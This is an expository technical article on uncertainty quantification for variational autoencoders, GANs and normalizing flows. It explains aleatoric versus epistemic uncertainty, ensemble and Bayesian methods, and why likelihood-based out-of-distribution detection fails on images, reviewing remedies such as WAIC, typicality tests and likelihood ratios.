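# Uncertainty quantification for variational autoencoders, GANs and normalizing flows

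## The three kinds of model and what can be uncertain about them

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and can generate new examples from it. A model trained on photographs of faces, for instance, produces images of people who don't exist, and one trained on records of particle collisions produces new collision records. Some of these models also give the density of an input, a number that is higher where the learned distribution concentrates more of its examples. Variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and normalizing flows are three long-established families of deep generative model. Uncertainty quantification for these models means putting a number on how far off the learned distribution, or one output from it, may be, and then testing that number on cases with a known answer.

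A finite set of samples never determines a single distribution, so the learned distribution depends heavily on the design of the network, the training objective and the training algorithm. Ruthotto and Haber show this in *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) with two normalizing flows trained on the two-moons dataset, a toy problem whose points form two separate crescents in the plane. One flow, with 205,848 weights, joined the crescents with a strip of density where the data have none. The other, which had a different design and only 1,229 weights, kept them almost apart. Both had 20,000 training steps on the same kind of data, and a user with only one of them would not have known that the other gave a different density for the gap.

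### How each model works

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder. It rests on the assumption that every data point x arises in two steps. Chance first picks a latent code z, a vector of numbers that nobody observes, from a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. Then x comes from a distribution p(x|z), whose parameters a network called the decoder computes from z. The density of x is a sum over all possible codes, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, and with a neural network inside it this integral is intractable. A second network, the encoder, therefore takes x and outputs a Gaussian q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced it. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

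log p(x) ≥ ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here E is the average over codes from q(z|x), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs x well from its codes. The second keeps the encoder's Gaussians near the prior, so that codes drawn from the prior decode to sensible outputs.

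The gap between the two sides of the inequality is KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the error of the encoder. Ruthotto and Haber point out that this gap cannot be measured in practice, because neither the true posterior over codes nor p(x) can be computed. A variational autoencoder therefore gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the density) or, with extra sampling, an estimate of it. Kingma and Welling's estimator worked only for codes with fewer than five dimensions.

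The GAN takes a different route. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an output G(z). The discriminator D takes an input and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, one and the same quantity:

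min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over the data and the second is over the noise. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_G is the distribution of the generator's outputs. Substituting this into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_G, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. This is smallest when the generator reproduces the data distribution, in which case the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and an optimal discriminator. In practice, training alternates small updates to the two networks, and the generator can collapse, mapping many noise values to the same output.

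A GAN generates samples but does not compute the density p_G(x). Goodfellow and colleagues therefore estimated the log-likelihood of test images by centring a small Gaussian on each generated sample and summing the densities at each test image. This gave 225 ± 2 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but they warned that the method has high variance and performs badly in high dimensions. The ± 2 is the standard error across test images for one trained generator. It does not measure uncertainty about the model, and a second training run could give a result far outside that range.

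Normalizing flows became popular in 2015, according to Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker (2019), in *Normalizing Flows*, although the idea is some years older. A flow draws a point u from a simple base distribution, usually a Gaussian, and passes it through an invertible, differentiable transformation T with trainable weights, so that x = T(u). Every x then comes from exactly one u, and the change-of-variables formula, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, set out in full, gives its density:

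p(x) = p_u(T⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T⁻¹ at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T⁻¹ changes a small volume there. For example, in one dimension with T(u) = 2u + 1, the point x = 1 comes from u = 0, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.40. T doubles the length of every interval without changing its probability, so the density at x = 1 is half as large, 0.20. Practical flows chain many such transformations and multiply the determinants, and u must have as many dimensions as x. A continuous flow replaces the chain with a velocity field that carries points from noise to data, and flow matching trains it by regression on that velocity.

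The three kinds of model differ in whether they can give an exact likelihood, a bound on it, or neither. *Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021) compares models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood per pixel value (lower is better). It lists an exact value of 3.35 for a flow named Glow, an upper bound of 4.54 for a convolutional variational autoencoder, and no value for any GAN.

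### Three objects of doubt

A user who flags unusual inputs by their low density cares how much log p(x) would change if training on the same data had produced a different model.

A conditional model generates an output x for a given condition c. For example, it might produce a sharp image from a blurred one. The user cares about that single output and wants an interval around it that contains the true sharp image. Such an interval makes little sense for an unconditional model, because a generated face that belongs to no real person has no true version to compare it with.

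A physicist who generates a million artificial collisions to estimate the fraction above some energy relies on the whole learned distribution. Generating ten million reduces the statistical noise in the estimate, but the estimate converges to the model's value, which may differ from the true one. More samples from the same model can't show how large that difference is.

### Randomness inside the model

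Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread in the data distribution itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right. Collecting more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. All three families of model contain probabilities, but none of these probabilities represent epistemic uncertainty.

The encoder's Gaussian q(z|x) describes which codes could have produced x given one fixed decoder. Kingma and Welling estimated the decoder's weights as a single best value and gave a distribution only to the code. To see the difference, imagine endless training data. The weights would settle and the epistemic uncertainty would vanish, yet q(z|x) would keep its width, because a smudged digit still fits several codes. (An appendix to their paper does derive a bound with a distribution over the weights as well, but leaves the experiments to future work.)

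In a GAN, the noise z makes the outputs vary. Their spread is that of the learned distribution, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty, but the estimate can be bad. For example, a generator that has collapsed onto a few outputs has a small spread even though its error is large.

A flow's likelihood is exact, but only for the one set of weights that training produced. A flow also lacks the autoencoder's distribution over codes, because x determines u uniquely, and for this reason Papamakarios and colleagues object to calling u a latent variable. Both two-moons flows gave precise densities for the gap between the crescents, but the densities differed. Flows can also assign a higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to images like their training data. *HybridFlow* (2025) uses a conditional flow only for aleatoric uncertainty and a separate predictive model for epistemic uncertainty.

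However, epistemic uncertainty can also appear in the spread of a single model's samples. In *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) trained conditional flow-matching models on a nearly noiseless wavy function and stopped before the networks had fitted the fast oscillations. The samples had a larger variance than the true distribution, and the excess shrank with further training. This excess is epistemic in origin, but nobody can distinguish it from noise in the data using the learned distribution alone.

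### Splitting the total

Measuring epistemic uncertainty takes more than one candidate model. Write θ for the weights of a network and D for the training data. The weight posterior p(θ|D) is the probability distribution over weights given the data. Averaging the models over it gives the predictive distribution p(x|D) = ∫ p(x|θ) p(θ|D) dθ, which in practice is the plain average of a handful of models. The law of total variance then splits the variance of an output into two parts:

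Var[x|D] = E_θ[Var(x|θ)] + Var_θ(E[x|θ])

The aleatoric part of the variance is the average of the models' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. Suppose three generators produce outputs with means 1, 2 and 3, each with variance 1. The aleatoric part is 1. The squared distances of the means from their average, 2, are 1, 0 and 1, so the epistemic part is 2/3 and the total is 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67. Treating the three models as a sample from a larger population means dividing by two instead of three, which gives an epistemic part of 1. With so few models, the choice of divisor affects the result as much as many of the refinements in the literature do.

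Variance only registers differences between means. Let one generator produce a Gaussian around 0 with variance 1, and let another produce values near −1 half the time and near +1 the other half. Both have mean 0 and variance of about 1, so the epistemic variance is zero, although the distributions look nothing alike. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes this point and sets beside the variance a split by entropy. Entropy, H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, measures how spread out a distribution is, whatever its shape. The split is

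I(x; θ) = H[p(x|D)] − E_θ[H(p(x|θ))]

or total entropy minus average entropy. The left side is the mutual information between output and weights, which stands for the epistemic part, and the average entropy stands for the aleatoric part. An equivalent form, which *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists beside its rivals, is the average KL divergence of each model from the averaged model. In the example with means 1, 2 and 3, each Gaussian has an entropy of 1.42 nats (units of the natural logarithm), their average distribution has about 1.67, and the mutual information is about 0.25.

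With M equally weighted models, mutual information cannot exceed log M, which is 1.10 nats for three models however much their outputs differ, whereas the epistemic variance can grow without limit. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, derive a bound of this kind and illustrate its practical effect with five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One fifth of their test images were photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers could not label correctly, yet those images did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the familiar ones. The log M limit is arithmetic, so it applies to generative models too. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a further defect, that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, and uses a variance split for that reason.

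The choice between the variance split and the entropy split also depends on what each model can compute. The variance split needs only samples, so it works for all three families, one pixel or one measured quantity at a time. The entropy split needs densities, which a flow provides. A variational autoencoder provides only a bound on the log density, and subtracting one such bound from another does not give a bound on the difference. A GAN would need a density estimate of the kind that Goodfellow and colleagues distrusted.

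The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that it is a modelling convention and that the same variability can be classed as either. For example, if a model generates a detector's energy reading without the particle's angle of arrival as an input, the spread due to the angle is aleatoric, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. If the angle is added as an input, the same spread becomes a dependence that the network can learn from more data.

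### Many models from one dataset

By Bayes' rule, the posterior over the weights θ is proportional to p(D|θ) p(θ), the likelihood of the data times a prior over the weights. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network with thousands or millions of weights, so five approximations are common.

Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape of height U(θ) = −log p(D|θ) − log p(θ), so that probable weights lie in the valleys. Each step estimates the slope from a small random batch of data and updates a velocity v and the weights:

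v ← (1 − a)v − η∇U(θ) + noise of variance 2aη,  θ ← θ + v

The step size is η and the friction is a. Friction removes energy from the particle and noise restores it, balanced so that, over a long run with small steps, the particle spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Snapshots taken along the path serve as the models. Gillis and Trappenberg judge sampling methods of this type more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, but say they need a lot of computation and are sensitive to their settings.

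Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own Gaussian, with a trainable mean and width, and adjusts these to minimize the KL divergence between the product of all the Gaussians and the true posterior. The objective is again an ELBO, but over weights instead of codes. Drawing one value per weight yields one model. The method doubles the number of trainable parameters, and it misses any correlation between weights because it treats them as independent.

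Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of M networks trained from different random starting weights, are the simplest of the five to carry out. They take M times as much compute as one network. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the gold standard among the methods in their survey, because separate training runs end in different low-loss regions, while many methods that take less compute explore only one. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) takes a frequentist view and separates the variance between models into the randomness of training and the variability of the data. Members trained on the same dataset from different random starts vary only in the training part, so their spread can understate how much predictions would change with a new dataset.

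Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random subset of a network's units at every step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so each of T passes uses a different subset of the network. The usual uncertainty estimate, given in *From Aleatoric to Epistemic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is the variance of the T predictions around their mean. The method needs one training run, but the estimate depends partly on the share of units switched off, which the user chooses.

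The Laplace approximation also needs only one trained network. It takes the best weights θ*, computes the matrix H of second derivatives of U there, and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. The more steeply the loss curves in a direction, the less the weights can vary in that direction. H is far too large to store for a whole network, so users simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer.

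These methods do not suit the three families equally well. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and the Laplace approximation all start from the likelihood p(D|θ), which a flow computes exactly. A variational autoencoder provides only a lower bound on it, and a GAN needs a substitute. A deep ensemble needs only a repeatable training procedure. The methods also give different results. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work from 2021 that ran full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, without small batches, as a reference and found that approximations that need less computation often differ from it substantially.

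Even a perfect weight posterior would cover only the models that the network can represent. In the two-moons problem, for example, any flow that covers both crescents must also put some density between them, because the flow is smooth and invertible and its Gaussian base is connected. If a hundred such flows put similar density in the gap, the estimated epistemic uncertainty there would be small, although all hundred would be wrong. As Aldomà and colleagues write, an ensemble measures "disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones." Larger networks can represent more models, but this does not solve the problem. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the estimated epistemic uncertainty became small as models grew, even with little training data.

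### Scores for an uncertainty estimate

Disagreement between models can miss an error that they share, so the check has to use data with known answers. Three measures are used for most of these checks.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, from familiar ones. It is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input has a higher score for unusualness than a random familiar input. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two out-of-distribution inputs score 3 and 5, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank out-of-distribution inputs as more normal than familiar ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying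 every uncertainty by ten leaves it unchanged, and a high AUROC is not evidence that the uncertainties are the right size.

Coverage concerns the sizes. It is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. Sharma and colleagues write it as

coverage = (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ ∈ C(cᵢ)]

where C(cᵢ) is the model's interval for condition cᵢ and the bracket counts 1 if the true value xᵢ lies inside it and 0 if not. Intervals meant to hold 68% of the truth should do so in about 68% of cases. With 100 test cases chance alone moves the result by about 5 percentage points, so small test sets can expose only gross failures. Coverage is also an average over cases, and intervals that are too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones can still reach exactly 68%.

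The pull is the error divided by the stated uncertainty, (prediction − truth)/σ. Over many cases, calibrated Gaussian uncertainties give pulls with mean 0 and width 1. A width of 2 means the stated uncertainties are half as large as they should be, and a mean away from 0 suggests a systematic shift.

The right σ for the denominator of a pull depends on whether the numerator compares the prediction with a single measurement or with the true mean. In the example of three generators with means 1, 2 and 3, the joint prediction is 2. If a new measurement is 4.5, its difference from the prediction reflects both data noise and uncertainty about the model, so the right σ is the total, √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. The pull is then −1.9, which is unusual but possible. Dividing by the epistemic part alone, √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, would give −3.1 and a false alarm. If 4.5 were instead the true mean, obtained from a very long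 series of measurements, the noise would have averaged out and −3.1 would be the correct pull.

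## Likelihoods that rank foreign images as more likely, and ensembles as a remedy

In 2018 two groups found that well-trained models that compute the density of an input often assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. This is a problem for a method of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection that researchers have proposed since the 1990s, in which a user rejects every input whose density falls below some threshold. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains why the method looked reasonable. Maximizing the likelihood of the training data also minimizes, on average, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model, so a well-trained model would be expected to have high density around familiar images and low density elsewhere.

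### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a small version of the flow Glow, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN. PixelCNN is an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities to get an exact likelihood for the whole image. They trained each kind of model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and on CIFAR-10. Then they computed likelihoods for images from another source: MNIST digits for the clothes models, and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for the CIFAR-10 models. In all six cases the foreign images had higher likelihoods than the training images. These are the averages for Glow in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely:

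| Glow trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

The gap between new CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap for a whole image is about 3,300 bits, and the density of a house number is higher by a factor of roughly 2³³⁰⁰. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lay to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. The failure occurred in only one direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniformly grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher likelihood than any photograph, and random noise scored 15.773.

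Nalisnick and colleagues then looked at the two factors of the flow's density formula separately. The base density was slightly lower for house numbers, as hoped, but the determinant, or volume term, was higher by enough to outweigh this. They therefore trained a constant-volume Glow, whose volume term is the same for every image, but house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

For this simpler flow they could work out why. They approximated the log density around the average image by a parabola and assumed that both datasets have the same average image, which is nearly true here. The difference in mean log-likelihood then depends only on how widely the pixels vary in each dataset:

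E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR[log p] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in the three colour channels. Each α comes from the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the base Gaussian. The squared terms can't be negative, so the formula gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever weights training produces. House numbers have about the same mean as CIFAR-10 images and less spread, so they sit inside the CIFAR-10 distribution. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that any image's likelihood would rise when the group moved its pixels closer to mid-grey.

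They also trained an ensemble of five Glows from different random starts and averaged their densities, p(x) = (1/5) Σ p(x|θₘ), but the histograms hardly changed. The formula suggests one reason, that every member errs in the same direction. Another is that the logarithm of the average lies at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits below the logarithm of the largest density, so one overconfident member sets the result and disagreement among the others has almost no effect.

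### Subtracting the disagreement

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the same failure independently and used the ensemble differently. They trained five models from different random starts on the full training set and scored an input by the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistic that Sumio Watanabe had devised to estimate how well a fitted model predicts new data:

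WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

A low score marks the input as unusual. Suppose three models give a familiar image log-likelihoods of −99, −100 and −101, and a foreign image −85, −90 and −95. The foreign image has the higher mean, −90 against −100, but also the higher variance, 16.7 against 0.67. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives scores of −106.7 for the foreign image and −100.7 for the familiar one, so the foreign image is now correctly ranked as more unusual.

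With five Glows trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.075 with a single model's likelihood to 1.00 with WAIC, and for celebrity faces it rose from 0.756 to 0.997. Upside-down CIFAR-10 images stayed at chance with either likelihood or WAIC. For autoencoders trained on clothes, WAIC raised the AUROC for MNIST digits from 0.423 to 0.766, but the KL term of a single autoencoder's ELBO reached 0.871. GANs have no likelihood to average, so their score was the variance of the discriminator's output across an ensemble. With models trained on MNIST, this raised the AUROC for Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, from 0.527 with one discriminator to 0.812.

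Choi and colleagues were themselves unsure why WAIC worked. They fitted ensembles of Gaussians to Gaussian data and found that WAIC, like the likelihood, is highest at the centre and falls with distance from it. Glow maps house numbers closer to the centre of its base distribution than it maps CIFAR-10 photographs, so WAIC should have failed on house numbers, but it did not. Their later explanation was that the distance from the centre varied more between the five models for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10. They supposed that the likelihoods of images so different from the training data depend strongly on the starting weights.

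Others could not get the same result. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10, and the WAIC scores of house-number images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or lay above them. Neither the original group's optimizer nor its early stopping helped. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used five copies of PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, trained on images of clothes. WAIC gave an AUROC of 0.221 on MNIST digits, which was better than the 0.089 of plain likelihood but still far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

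This fragility is unsurprising given the size of the numbers. A gap of 3,300 bits is about 2,290 nats. For WAIC to close it, the variance of the log-likelihood between models must be larger for house numbers than for photographs by the same amount. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 48 nats, or 0.02 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions. Whether WAIC scores near 1 or near 0 therefore depends on a difference between training runs that is far too small to show in the usual quality figures.

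The ranking also depends on the units of the log-likelihoods. Suppose the images in the example above have ten dimensions and every log-likelihood is divided by ten, as in papers that report values per dimension. The means shrink tenfold and the variances a hundredfold. The foreign image now scores −9.17 and the familiar one −10.01, so the ranking is wrong again. Log-likelihoods in nats for the whole image are the natural choice in Watanabe's derivation, but the task of detecting foreign images gives no reason to prefer them.

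### High density without typical membership

The 2019 paper that could not reproduce WAIC proposed its own explanation for the failure. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but nearly all its samples lie at a distance close to √d, in a region information theorists call the typical set, because volume grows so quickly with distance. For d = 3,072, that distance is 55.4. The density at the mean is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of an ordinary sample, but nobody will ever draw a sample near the mean. House numbers might have high density under a CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, which would also explain why such a model never generates images that look like house numbers.

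An input belongs to the typical set if its negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy H of the model. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of M images:

ε = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

They estimated H by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set a threshold, they drew 50 random batches of M familiar images from outside the training set, computed ε for each batch, and took the 99th percentile. Any batch with a larger ε counts as foreign. Unlike the old threshold on density, this test also rejects batches whose likelihoods are too high.

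With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all batches of ten, while flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did worse on other pairs of datasets, flagging only 20% of ten-image CIFAR-10 batches when Glow was trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothes gave letters in various typefaces almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothes, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches even at 25 images each. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs also peaked at the same value as those of faces. A test that uses only the likelihood cannot separate sets whose likelihoods match this closely.

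A batch test also requires that all its images come from one source, which a user screening inputs one at a time can't assume. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, scored single images by the distance of their log-likelihood from the average, in effect the same test with M = 1. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 this gave an AUROC of 0.845 on house numbers, against 0.083 for plain likelihood. On celebrity faces it fell from 0.621 to 0.458. (Their comparison with other methods undersells the typicality test. It lists 0.420 for house numbers in a table of AUROCs, but that figure is the 42% of two-image batches that the test flagged.)

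Glow's codes also fit the theory badly. Choi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers and faces all landed at average distances between 42 and 54 from the centre, whereas a perfect flow would put its training data at about 55.4. When they used the distance from that radius as a score, the AUROC was 0.744 on house numbers and 0.229 on faces. Typicality explains how a region can have high density but no samples, but a usable detector needs a model accurate enough that familiar data fall in its typical set.

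### Background pixels and simple images

Ren and colleagues proposed that most of an image's likelihood comes from parts that carry no information about its subject. Under their PixelCNN++ trained on clothes, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and digits have more black around them than clothes do. The remedy is to split the input into background x_B and meaning x_S, assume that the two are independent, and divide out the background with a second model:

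LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x) ≈ log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)

The second model, θ₀, was trained on copies of the training images with a random share of the pixels, usually 10 to 20%, replaced. This noise destroys the shapes but leaves the background statistics roughly intact, so the background terms cancel in the likelihood ratio. For digits against clothes, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. The ratio also helped with DNA fragments from bacteria, where the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C. It raised the AUROC for unknown classes of bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755, while an ensemble of five models with WAIC reached 0.628.

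Serrà and colleagues offered a broader explanation, that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels over ever larger blocks, and watched the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 Glow rise at every step until the images were a single colour. They then measured complexity as L(x), the size of the image file in bits per dimension after lossless compression. For CIFAR-10 models the correlation between L and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Their score subtracts one from the other:

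S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with log₂ p(x) also per dimension. Suppose a model needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and the compressor needs 4.5, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The photograph scores −1.0 and the house number −0.2, so the house number is the more suspicious of the two, although the model found it cheaper to describe. A compressor amounts to a general-purpose probability model with p₀(x) = 2 to the power of minus the file size, so S is again a likelihood ratio.

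The scores for the two standard pairs come from different models and are only roughly comparable:

| Score and model | Source | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| WAIC, five autoencoders or Glows | Choi and colleagues | 0.766 | 1.000 |
| WAIC, five PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.221 | – |
| Likelihood ratio, PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.994 | 0.930 |
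| Complexity score S, Glow | Serrà and colleagues | 0.998 | 0.950 |

These corrections lose much of their advantage on other dataset pairs. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tested them on an autoencoder trained on images of clothes. On digits, the likelihood ratio raised the plain likelihood's AUROC from 0.165 to 0.864, and the complexity score raised it to 0.932. On house numbers, however, the ratio lowered it from 0.998 to 0.546, and on random noise the complexity score lowered it from 1.000 to 0.490. The choice of compressor can matter as much as the choice of method. For a Glow trained on clothes, Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 on digits when the complexity score uses FLIF and 0.493 when it uses JPEG2000.

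*Resultant* (2024) gives a reason for the reversals. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood widens the gap in average score between familiar and foreign inputs only if that model gives foreign inputs a higher log-likelihood on average, and it narrows the gap if the model gives them a lower one. More generally, *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) shows that each of these scores compares the model with a stand-in for the foreign distribution, which for plain likelihood is constant everywhere. How well a score works therefore depends on how closely its stand-in resembles the foreign inputs the model encounters. Ren and colleagues tuned their amount of noise on a third dataset of foreign images, which gave them a little advance knowledge of such inputs. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the ratio as a partial solution because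 the user has to discover the background statistics and train a model of them.

### What a flow learns from pixels

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, attributes the strong influence of simplicity and background on likelihood to the inductive bias of flows, the kind of solution that their design favours. Glow consists of coupling layers. Each one copies half of the pixel values unchanged and feeds them to a network that computes a scale and a shift for the other half. Training favours layers that predict one half well from the other, and the easiest way to predict a pixel is from its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in almost every natural image, so what the flow learns from photographs of horses also applies to house numbers, and works best on smooth surfaces.

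This fits the observation that the volume term, which comes from the scales, raised the likelihood of house numbers. But PixelCNN and the autoencoder have no coupling layers and fail in the same way, so the coupling layer's behavior can be at most one instance of a wider tendency to learn local regularities. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) replicated the failure with PixelCNN and suggested using it for compression, since a model trained on one kind of image can compress another kind even better than the kind it was trained on.

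If neighbouring pixels cause the problem, likelihoods should work better on data without neighbours, such as tables. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) addresses this contrast between images and tables. An early result from Choi and colleagues is consistent with that expectation. On a table of credit card transactions, the likelihood of a single autoencoder detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946, and WAIC raised this only to 0.947.

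Training time also matters, though the evidence is mixed. In the 2018 experiment, the likelihood gap between house numbers and photographs lasted throughout training, so stopping early would not have removed it. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models detect foreign images at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better, especially when the content of those images is quite different from that of the training images.

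### Whether a perfect density would help

Typicality and complexity could explain the ranking even for a perfect model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that estimation error is the more likely cause. If the process that produced CIFAR-10 would never produce a close-up of a house number, the true density there is zero, and any density the model puts there is an error. The typical-set explanation instead requires house numbers to lie in a region of high true density, which is odd for images that never occur. They also proved that no detector is guaranteed to do better than chance without some assumption about which foreign distributions matter, which is consistent with reading every score as a ratio against a stand-in.

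Part of the error may come from the base distribution. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that a single Gaussian is a poor fit for a dataset with many separate kinds of image. When they replaced it with a mixture of Gaussians, the likelihoods of foreign images fell for both standard dataset pairs.

Le Lan and Dinh raised a different objection in 2021, that a density depends on the coordinates used to write the data. If two inputs a and b have densities 0.4 and 0.1, b looks unusual. Rewriting the data on a scale that stretches the region around a eightfold and leaves the region around b unchanged makes the densities 0.05 and 0.1. Now a looks unusual, although no information has been added or removed. For images, a change of coordinates could be as simple as storing the logarithm of the brightness. Whether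 an input falls below a density threshold therefore depends on the coordinates, even if the model is exactly right.

The objection does not explain the experimental results by itself. The 2018 PixelCNN assigned probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling the values does not change their probabilities, yet the model still ranked house numbers as more likely. The objection does, however, distinguish between the remedies. A change of coordinates multiplies every model's density at x by the same factor. This factor cancels in a ratio of two densities and does not affect the variance of the log-likelihood across an ensemble, but it does shift the mean. WAIC subtracts the variance from the mean, so it also depends on the coordinates.

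Kamkari and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the geometry of the data explains why a model can assign images a high likelihood yet never generate them. Probability is density times volume, and data can lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Suppose a model spreads ordinary photographs over a width of 1 in every direction, and smooth, simple images over a width of 0.01 in a hundred of those directions. If both groups had equal probability, the simple images would have a density 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, times higher. The model could give all simple images together a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so that it would never generate one, and their density would still be 10¹⁵⁰ times that of a photograph. The proposed detector uses the trained model to estimate how many dimensions the data occupy around an input, and flags inputs that combine a high likelihood with a low dimension.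 Single-colour images, which vary in only three numbers, are the extreme case, and they had the highest likelihoods in both the 2018 and 2019 tests.

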